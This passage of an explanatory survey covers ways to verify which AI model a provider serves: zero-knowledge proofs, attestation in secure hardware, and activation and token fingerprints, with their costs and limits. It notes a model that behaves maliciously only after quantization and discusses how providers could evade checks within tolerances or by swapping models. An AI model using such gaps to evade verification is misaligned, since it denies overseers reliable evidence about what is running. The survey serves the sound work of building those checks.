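The proof also covers only one request. A company could serve the committed model to customers who ask for proofs and a different model to everyone else. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that proofs could help regulators enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. Regulators would need other evidence that no traffic bypassed the approved model. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rates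 twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use and finds none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the systems itself.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

A customer can't repeat a large model's calculations, even if she has the weights. Many recent proof systems get around this with the sumcheck protocol, which lets her check a long sum without adding up the terms herself. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains the protocol.

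Suppose that a model has two secret weights, 3 and 1, and multiplies them by the inputs 2 and 4. The developer claims that the total is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. It draws a straight line through each pair of numbers, so that the line gives the first number at $x = 0$ and the second at $x = 1$. For the weights, the line is $a(x) = 3 - 2x$, and for the inputs it is $b(x) = 2 + 2x$. Then:

1. The developer sends the product of the two lines, $q(x) = 6 + 2x - 4x^2$.
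2. The customer checks that $q(0) + q(1) = 6 + 4 = 10$.
3. She picks a random number, say 5, and calculates $q(5) = -84$.
4. The developer proves from its commitment that $a(5) = -7$. She calculates $b(5) = 12$ herself, and −7 × 12 is −84, as it should be.

If the developer had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different polynomial in step 1. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false total would pass the check only if the customer picked one of them. Real systems draw the random number from a very large set, with about $2^{124}$ members in one case. They also compute it by hashing what the developer has sent so far, so the proof fits in one file and nobody has to be online to ask questions.

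A sum of 4,096 products takes twelve of these rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. The protocol works with remainders after division by a large prime, which are whole numbers, so there is no rounding. For functions that aren't made of additions and multiplications, such as the exponential, a public table lists inputs with their outputs, and the developer proves that each pair used appears there.

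The value $a(5) = -7$ combines the secret weights, so someone who collected enough such values could solve for the weights. A zero-knowledge system therefore masks the values with random numbers.

### From GPT-2 to a model with 400 billion weights

Proofs were very slow until recently. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT, an earlier system, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Proving GPT-2's calculations on 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the same machine took to perform them. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104, 222 and 526 seconds for three sizes of GPT-2 on only 16 tokens, using 32 threads.

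Splitting the proof into parts can save time. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a GPT-2-sized model separately and links the proofs through a chain of SHA-256 digests. Sanjaya and colleagues let neighbouring parts of the model share a masked commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a developer can't end one part with certain numbers and start the next with others. After making these commitments, the developer can prove all the parts at the same time, which was up to 6.84 times as fast as zkGPT.

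In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It has proved the calculations of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these figures:

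- One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds of GPU time.
- The proof for such a request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and is good for about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

Infobae reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

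Hiding the weights limits how many requests one commitment can serve. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the maximum is 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests, presumably because the random numbers can mask only so many openings. After that, the developer has to commit again, and customers will want evidence that the new commitment covers the same weights.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't hide the model's architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. Solberg explains that, by default, a proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a given text. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use. If a company cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.

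A proof from Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of the reply, the rule for stopping, and any random choices, which follow from a seed that the company can't pick alone. On one GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba, in 92.5 seconds. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of that length. But Sable doesn't mask its openings. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

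### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Like Liang and colleagues' proofs of performance, these proofs cover a copy of the model that the developer has converted to whole numbers, but companies usually serve the floating-point original.

The two versions often choose different next tokens. In Solberg's test on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the BF16 original at 86.3 percent of positions. For FlashProve's version of Maverick, the most likely token differed from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. At 86.3 percent agreement, a 20-token reply would match in full only about 5 percent of the time if each token were independent. Models tend to give their top choice a higher probability in their own replies than in encyclopedia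 articles, so the real figure is probably higher, but most long replies would still differ somewhere.

Average quality drops much less. Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

The company could serve the whole-number version, so that the proof applies to the model people use. But then the safety tests have to use that version too, because the conversion is a form of quantization, and Liu and Tsai described attacks in which a model behaves maliciously only after quantization. Anyone can check the conversion of an open model by rerunning Sable's program, but if the weights are secret, an auditor would need to see both versions or rely on another proof.

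### Checking part of the work

Proving only part of the calculation takes less time. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the calculation into chunks. The company commits to the numbers that pass between all the chunks before it learns which ones it has to prove, so it can't compute only those honestly. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22 percent of the time needed to prove all of them. If the company falsified a single chunk in the middle, it would go undetected at least 85 percent of the time. Using a different model throughout would mean falsifying far more chunks, which would be easier to detect. The proofs also use a fixed-point version of the model, which agreed with the original at about 85 percent of positions.

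Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) avoid heavy cryptography in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The company uses a Merkle tree to commit to the weights in advance, and another for each request to commit to the output of every unit in the network. The customer then chooses a random path from the output back to the input, through one unit in each layer. For each unit on the path, the company reveals the weights and inputs, and the customer repeats the sum. The company produces this evidence in milliseconds per request, whereas zkLLM, an older system that produces full proofs, takes around 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights.

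In their experiments, this always exposed a substitute model that behaved very differently from the committed one. A deliberate forger is harder to catch, because if she falsifies one unit in a layer of $N$, a random path hits it with a probability of only $1/N$. In a layer of 4,096 units, the customer would need about 12,300 paths for a 95 percent chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary forgeries of language-model replies as an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the actual weights, so a company that wants to keep them secret can't use the method as it stands.

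In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to combine sampling with secrecy and to prove the computations of the same floating-point model the company serves. The company commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It records intermediate results while the model runs normally, and later proves a random sample of the operations. The proof of each operation allows for its rounding error. These errors don't build up, because every check starts from the inputs the GPU actually used.

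If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is false, $k$ random checks all miss it with a probability of $(1-\sigma)^k$. Song assumes that a cheat might try up to $2^{64}$ times and wants the overall chance of success to be below $2^{-40}$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 105 checks are enough, because

$$2^{64} \times 0.5^{105} = 2^{-41}.$$

The system needs this many in each of three categories, or 315 in total. Catching a company that falsifies only a tenth of the work takes 2,073, and the proof then requires 6.6 times as much computation.

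At the default setting, a company can therefore falsify just under half of the work in every reply and always pass. Song argues that this is acceptable because the realistic ways to save money, such as switching to a smaller model or quantizing all the weights, change far more than half. That may be enough for a customer who suspects she is getting a cheaper product, but it doesn't help someone who fears that the company has altered a few words. Song says that small changes to the output are outside the system's scope.

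Song is an independent researcher, and the evidence is still limited. The fastest version took 450.2 seconds to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and Song hasn't yet finished the argument that this version reveals nothing about the weights.

| System | Model tested | Reported time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | About 9 s per request on one H100 | Random sampling, long texts, secrecy of the architecture |
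| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | Secrecy of the weights |
| Sampled chunks | TinyLlama-1.1B | 22% of the time for a full proof | Certainty about the chunks it skips |
| Random paths | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds per request | Secrecy of the weights, protection against careful forgery |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450.2 s on one GPU | Protection against changes below the threshold |

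### Publishing the hash now and the weights later

A developer can also commit to a model today and publish it years later. In one proposal, the developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys, runs its safety tests inside secure hardware that keeps a complete record, and places the exact deployed files in escrow with a promise about when they will become public. For example, it might promise to release them once open models have overtaken them on every risk it tracks. Anyone can then hash the files, compare the result with the hash in the old name, and rerun the tests.

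This takes very little computing, since the developer only has to hash and store files. The evidence comes late, but a company that expects outsiders to eventually examine its model has a reason not to lie about it now. The escrow holder can also hash the files on the day they arrive, which would reveal an empty or false deposit early.

Rerunning old tests is harder than checking a hash, because the released weights may give different replies on other hardware unless the developer used reproducible kernels. The hash in the model's name would also let thieves confirm that a stolen copy is genuine, so a commitment with a random value is safer, provided that the random value goes into escrow too. The escrow copy could also be stolen. If the developer decides when open models have caught up, it can put off the release indefinitely, so someone else should probably make that decision.

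Developers could publish commitments without waiting for faster proofs or an escrow system, but none seems to have published one, or even a plain digest, for the weights of a closed model. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* notes that FlashProve depends on developers publishing such a value for each model they release, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its own products.

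## Can secure hardware vouch for the weights being served?

Producing a zero-knowledge proof still takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the reply it covers. A customer who trusts the chip's maker can get similar evidence with far less computing, often only a few percent more than the reply itself takes. The server's hardware records a digest of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the company running the server can't access. The customer then compares the signed digest with a published one.

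### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose contents the computer's own operator can't read or change. According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, and the hardware detects tampering with that memory, such as someone restoring an older copy. The hardware can also sign a statement identifying the software it loaded at launch.

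Recent Intel and AMD processors protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The operator can start it, stop it or cut off its network, but can read its data only in encrypted form.

NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100 generation. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that data inside the GPU and its memory stays unencrypted, because the design assumes attackers can't reach it there. The system encrypts data that crosses the link between the CPU and the GPU. Blackwell chips such as the B200 also encrypt traffic between GPUs, which H100 systems leave unencrypted.

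One protected machine can include up to eight GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Eight B200s together have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each but not at two. NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack of chips.

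### Remote attestation

The signed statement is useful only if someone far away can check it. This check is called remote attestation, and it starts with a measurement of everything the machine loads. One common rule for measuring a sequence of items is

$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x)),$$

where $x$ is the next item, such as the firmware or the operating system, and $m$ is the running measurement. The machine applies the rule before it starts each item. If any item differs, the final value differs too, and software that starts later can't erase what came before it.

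NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how a verifier checks the measurements. With one addition, the procedure is:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The machine collects measurements of the virtual machine from the processor, and of the firmware and settings from the GPU. It ties both to the nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
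3. The chips sign the evidence. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the signing key is fused into the chip at the factory.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It rejects the machine if, for example, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
5. The signed evidence also includes a public key that the machine has just generated, and the user encrypts her messages with it.

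*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a research design that adds the public key. Without the key, a company could pass the nonce to a machine serving the claimed weights, return that machine's report, and answer the user's questions from a different machine.

Attestation usually happens once, when a machine starts, so it doesn't delay individual replies. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor and the NVIDIA GPUs together.

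### Getting the weights into the measurement

The hardware measures the software at launch, but the weights load from disk afterwards. An ordinary report therefore identifies the program the server runs but not the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs language models in protected machines, describes how its tool Modelwrap solves this. The description and timings come from the company itself, although the code is open source.

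Modelwrap downloads a specific revision of a model and packs the weights and configuration files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Tinfoil puts the root of the tree into the kernel command line, a short text of settings that the operating system's kernel receives when it starts. The hardware's measurement covers this text, so it also covers the root.

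When the server loads the model, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks each block against the root before passing it on. If a block doesn't match, the program gets a read error instead of the data. If the company replaces the root to serve a cheaper model, the measurement changes and the customer's check fails. If it keeps the old root and swaps the files, the server can't read them.

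Storing a 32-byte digest for each 4,096-byte block adds 0.78 percent to the storage needed, and the higher levels of the tree add very little more, which matches the 0.8 percent that Tinfoil reports. For Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, the tree covers about 135 million blocks but has only four levels, because each block holds 128 digests. Building the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Reading a model from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer with the checks, but the server normally does this only when it starts.

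Signing the files, as the OpenSSF format does, gives weaker protection here, because a dishonest operator could change the disk after the user's program has verified the signature. Modelwrap checks the data as the server reads it.

The checks stop once the weights are in the GPU's memory. After that, the customer relies on the memory protection and on the measured program, which must not alter the weights or load an adapter from elsewhere. She needs someone to read that program's source code and confirm that it produces the measured binary, which is possible if the build is reproducible.

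### Why rounding doesn't matter

Modelwrap hashes the stored bytes in place. It doesn't repeat the training or compare replies, so it isn't affected when two chips add numbers in different orders. The company can use its fastest kernels, choose tokens at random and serve replies of any length. The digest is of the file the server loads, not of a whole-number copy.

The measurement doesn't show where the weights came from, though secure hardware could in principle help with that too. A protected machine could hash the code, the data and the starting weights, train the model, and sign a statement linking those hashes to the final weights. An auditor who trusted the hardware could then check the training inputs without repeating the run. Schnabl and colleagues suggest something similar for fine-tuning. Pretraining on thousands of GPUs would require many protected machines to attest to one another,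 and none of the measurements described below covers more than eight GPUs.

### Closed weights and attested evaluations

Anyone can check a published model by downloading the same revision, running Modelwrap and comparing the root with the one in the attestation report. If the weights are secret, customers can tell from a matching root only that they are getting the same model as yesterday, not whether it is the model a safety institute tested.

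An institute that may handle the weights could calculate the root and publish it with its findings, as with a commitment. Schnabl and colleagues propose a method in which the institute doesn't need to see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the test questions:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A fresh protected machine starts. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted tests.
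3. The machine hashes the model and the tests, runs the tests, and releases one overall score.
4. The hardware signs a statement that links the model's digest, the tests' digest and the score. The machine publishes it in a public log.
5. When the company later serves the model, the protected server fetches this statement and refuses to load a model with any other digest.
6. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. A user who gets a harmful reply can take the statement to the regulator.

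Since the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the model to answer them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on ordinary processor cores. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an unprotected GPU. By the prices in the paper's results, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for an unprotected processor. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU.

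The prototype also had to use a version quantized to 4 bits, which scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit model on the GPU. The design allows a protected machine to do the quantization and sign a statement that one file came from the other, so that the company can serve the full model when only the quantized one has been tested. Relying on that test is the weakest part of the proposal, because a quantized model can behave differently from the original. With protected GPUs, the auditor can test the exact file that the company will serve.

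### How much slower is a protected GPU?

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at full speed, but communication is slower because every command from the processor to the GPU has to cross an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, measured about 12 extra microseconds per command on a B200. In their test program, which issued 181 commands for each token-generating step, a step took 6.4 milliseconds with protection and 2.6 without, or 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the 181 commands on the GPU and replayed them with a single command, the protected version was only 4 percent slower than the unprotected one.

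Results for real models therefore depend on the software:

| Measured by | Chips | Generating replies | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second | Not tested |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% slower when tuned, 30% to 40% with standard software | 10% to 13% slower |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | From about 1% to over 100% longer between tokens | 18% to 32% slower |
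| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15% to 17% fewer tokens per second | Not tested |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a headline figure of 98 percent of normal speed, but the 14 results it lists average about 96 percent. Verma and Drean, who work at Tinfoil, saw their largest slowdown on a server with few requests, where the fixed delay per step is spread over little work. The last row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla. They report gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divided by the slower speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent.

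### Whom the customer has to trust

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, whereas an attestation report is a statement signed by a chip. The customer has to trust the firmware of the processor and the GPU, and trust that their makers built them correctly and kept the keys secret. Anyone who obtained a chip's signing key could sign a report for weights that the machine had never loaded.

Physical security is the hardest requirement. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's design protects against basic physical attacks, such as devices that tap the link between the processor and the GPU, but they list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken secure environments of this kind.

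Cloud customers can reasonably accept this risk, since their main worry is usually a curious employee or another customer on the same server. It is a bigger problem for a regulator who suspects an AI company that owns its data centre, because the company has the machines in its possession. If the company rents its machines, it would need the cloud provider's help to tamper with them. A regulator could also require an independent firm to guard the machines.

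Who is protected also depends on how the hardware is set up. NVIDIA documents a mode for AI labs that run their own dedicated servers, in which the lab's software and administrators "remain trusted". This mode protects the lab from the owner of the building but doesn't protect outsiders from the lab. Outsiders would need one of the other two modes, which protect a virtual machine or a container (a packaged program) from the software that manages the server.

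Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same evaluation on hardware from several makers, so that each user can rely on a maker they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because a thief has to break only one of the systems.

### What companies offer today

The chips are on the market, but the large AI services don't let their customers use them to check a model. Ansari examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026 and found that none of them gives customers an attestation of the model that produces its replies, although Google and Amazon rent out protected machines.

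None of the services supplies a certificate that ties each reply to particular weights, and none signs its evaluation results. Anthropic signs the reasoning that Claude produces before answering, but only so that its own servers can recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back. Ansari expects that companies could offer attested replies within two to three years if a regulator required them, and attributes the delay to business decisions rather than missing technology.

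NVIDIA's design for closed models instead lets a developer install a secret model in a customer's own data centre. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the weights arrive encrypted, and the developer's key service releases the key only after the machine passes attestation. The customer's administrators can run the service but cannot read the model. NVIDIA says that both sides can verify the approved environment, but the developer builds the software image and encrypts the weights. The customer can confirm that the approved package is running, but needs an outside evaluation to learn anything about the model inside it.

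## Can an identifier tolerate small numerical differences?

A checker who can't get an attestation report can still compare the results of a model's calculations, but differences in rounding rule out an exact hash of those results. She needs an identifier that barely changes when only the rounding differs and changes a lot when someone has altered the model.

### How server load changes a reply

Even a single server with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token, so the replies should be identical.

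For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the replies had the same first 102 tokens, up to the word "in" after Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

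The server's arithmetic is deterministic in that exactly the same set of requests gives the same bits. But a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and when the batch is small, kernels may split each sum among several processing units, as cuBLAS does with split-K. A reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on this work.

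Attention adds a complication because the server caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. Suppose a kernel adds 32 terms at a time, with 80 terms in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new terms separately, it needs three blocks for the cached terms and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs only four blocks, so the terms are grouped differently.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by merging the groups first and always cutting the sum into pieces of the same size. With its kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the kernels increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Identical replies are guaranteed only when the hardware and software are fixed, so a checker with different chips still needs to allow for small numerical differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)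 adds that in mixture-of-experts models, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

### Hashes that group similar inputs

A locality-sensitive hash function gives nearby inputs the same output most of the time and distant inputs the same output rarely. More exactly, the user draws a function $h$ at random from a family. For two distances $r < R$ and two probabilities $p > q$, the family must satisfy

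$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] \ge p \ \text{ if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are at most } r \text{ apart},$$

$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] \le q \ \text{ if they are at least } R \text{ apart}.$$

For single numbers, one can divide the number line into buckets of width $w$, starting at a random point, and return the index of the bucket that contains the number. Two numbers that differ by $d < w$ share a bucket with probability $1 - d/w$.

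Suppose the buckets have width 1, rounding moves a model's internal numbers by 0.01, and quantizing the weights moves them by 0.05. An honest server's number then lands in the wrong bucket 1 percent of the time, and a quantized model's number 5 percent of the time. The checker can learn almost nothing from one number, so she compares 100 and raises an alarm if too many mismatch.

| Mismatches that trigger an alarm | False alarms, honest server | Quantized models missed |
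|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 25.8% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 43.6% |

A stricter threshold catches more substitutions but also wrongly flags more honest servers. Comparing more numbers reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 numbers and an alarm at 25 mismatches, each error rate is below one in 10,000. These rates assume that mismatches are independent, but in a real model one early rounding difference can affect many later numbers.

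She can't put the numbers into buckets and then apply SHA-256 to the whole list. With 4,096 numbers and a 1 percent chance of a mismatch in each, all the buckets would match only about once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Practical methods therefore keep the numbers separate and measure how many differ, or by how much.

### Comparing activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model calculates internally while producing its reply. The last hidden layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 activations for each token. The provider, meaning the company running the model, records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens.

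Large activations are more reliable because small ones often result from large numbers cancelling out, which leaves mostly rounding error. In a test with 2,000 requests, the exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per point. Ong and colleagues save space by storing a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if the value at position 1 is 4 and the value at position 3 is 8, the line $2x + 2$ passes through both points, and its two coefficients replace four numbers. For 128 points, the provider stores 128 two-byte coefficients, which it calculates using modular arithmetic on whole numbers to avoid rounding. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full activations would take 262,000.

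The verifier needs her own copy of the model:

1. She feeds it the prompt and the finished reply together. One pass is enough, whereas writing the reply took a separate pass for each token.
2. She finds her own 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At a position that the provider didn't record, the polynomial gives an arbitrary value, which usually counts as a mismatch.
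3. She compares the exponents and, where they agree, the stored digits.
4. For BF16, she rejects the reply if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the digits differ by more than 10 on average or by a median of more than 8.

When the same model ran on different GPUs and with different attention kernels, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. Any threshold from 28 to 66 would have separated the first case from the other two.

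Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, but they set the thresholds after looking at these error statistics, and most of the changes they tested were large. They expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to detect. They also found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization.

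Developers have used TOPLOC outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world, says that checking a batch was up to 100 times faster than generating it. The checkers can also pick batches at random, so contributors don't know which ones will be checked, and they lose their reward if a batch fails.

A provider could still cheat by writing the reply with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text to get valid activations. The activations show only that the large model processed the text, not that it wrote the reply.

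### Comparing token choices

Karvonen and colleagues check how the provider chose the tokens. Many programs add a random number to each candidate token's score and take the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number. If the provider reveals the seed, the verifier can generate the same random numbers and should nearly always get the same token. A method called Token-DiFR measures how far the verifier's total for the provider's token is below her highest total. If she calculates totals of 14.32 for "red" and 14.30 for "blue", and the provider chose "blue", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. A gap of 2 would be suspicious. She averages the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values.

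In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest providers and the verifier. Detection was measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For models quantized to 4 bits, AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Storing the attention cache in FP8, a subtler change, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With changes this small, over 95 percent of tokens often still match, so each token provides little evidence.

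Detection was hardest with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest providers used different GPUs and layouts. The standard Token-DiFR score could not reliably detect an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but other ways of combining the gaps could.

One honest set-up, using Hugging Face's software, deviated about as much as the FP8 cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that set-up out of their main baseline for this model, and say users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable. Hatta's proposal to certify retrained models within a numerical tolerance has the same difficulty.

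A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs no shared seed. Both sides multiply the activations by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into 2 to 32 while roughly preserving distances. The verifier then measures the distance between her compressed numbers and the provider's. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization, and the method needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC.

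Like TOPLOC, it can't rule out that a small model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheater must still run the correct model and so saves nothing. But they also say that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, so a cheater could still save much of the computing time.

Customers of services that host open models can already use Token-DiFR without a seed by sending requests at temperature zero, which uses no random numbers. But a dishonest host could serve the right model for those requests and a different one for the rest.

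### Comparing probabilities

A provider could also report the probabilities behind its model's choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a system called LOGIC, which records the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities at selected positions so that a verifier can recalculate them. The verifier has to know how much these probabilities vary when the provider is honest.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this for four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each test question alongside 1, 3, 7 or 15 others, then repeated the runs with different accompanying questions. They stopped comparing once the texts diverged, so every probability they compared followed the same words.

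The variation was similar for all the models and chips. It was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. One reason is how the program turns scores into probabilities. If rounding shifts one token's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$ relative to the others, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.0125, but one of 0.99 moves by only 0.0005. A difference of 0.01 should therefore concern a verifier more at 0.99 than at 0.5. The formula is only a partial explanation, because it predicts nearly three times as much variation at 0.5 as at 0.1, while Fu and colleagues found that variation was largely constant between those values. They used one GPU at a time, and splitting a model across several would probably add more variation.

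Averages of probabilities are easier to fake than individual values. A verifier without the seed can calculate the average probability her own model assigns to the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider using a quantized model can adjust the temperature until this average looks right. Detection using this average then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

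### Describing the model itself

The methods above check individual replies. Others describe the model, so that someone can recognise it after harmless changes. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, HuRef (Zeng and colleagues, 2024). HuRef uses a network's weights to calculate quantities that stay the same when someone reorders its units.

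The small network discussed earlier, with input weights (1, 2) and output weights (3, 4), shows how this is possible. Swapping or rescaling its units doesn't change the product of each unit's two weights, so the sum of the products, 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11, also stays the same. This example is much simpler than HuRef.

Two networks can match without behaving alike. For example, a network with one input weight of −1 and one output weight of −11 also gives 11, but it returns 0 at $x = 1$, where the original returns 11. Liu and colleagues say that descriptors of this kind have to withstand mild fine-tuning but usually fail after distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs.

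*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses a model's internal states instead. It gives each model 250 fixed prompts, takes the model's state two layers before the end, and converts it into a list of the 20 most likely next tokens. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that two models' lists share by the number that appear in either list. If two lists of 20 share 12 tokens, the similarity is 12/28, or 0.43. The final score is the average over all prompts.

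| Models compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A model and its 8-bit version | 0.92 |
| A model and its 4-bit version | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| The most similar pair of different models | 0.81 |
| Models trained on identical data, with no weights in common | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned models and the models they started from | 0.39 |
| Models with no documented relationship | 0.22 |

A threshold that accepts every 4-bit copy can be at most 0.82. The closest pair of different models, Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-trained version, scored 0.81, which leaves almost no room to separate copies from different models. Pairs of models that share only training data also scored higher than pairs of a fine-tuned model and its parent, so the score doesn't simply measure shared weights.

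The method is better at finding a model's relatives. For five models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning other companies' models, the true parent ranked first once and second four times among 33 candidates. TokenPrint also treats quantization as harmless, which suits someone tracing a stolen model, while Karvonen and colleagues try to detect it, which suits a customer who paid for full precision.

### What a cheat could hide within the tolerance

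All these tolerances come from measurements of machines that ran the computation correctly. Someone cheating could shift every intermediate number as far as the tolerance allows, in whichever direction helps them, and nobody has proved that many such shifts can't add up to a different reply.

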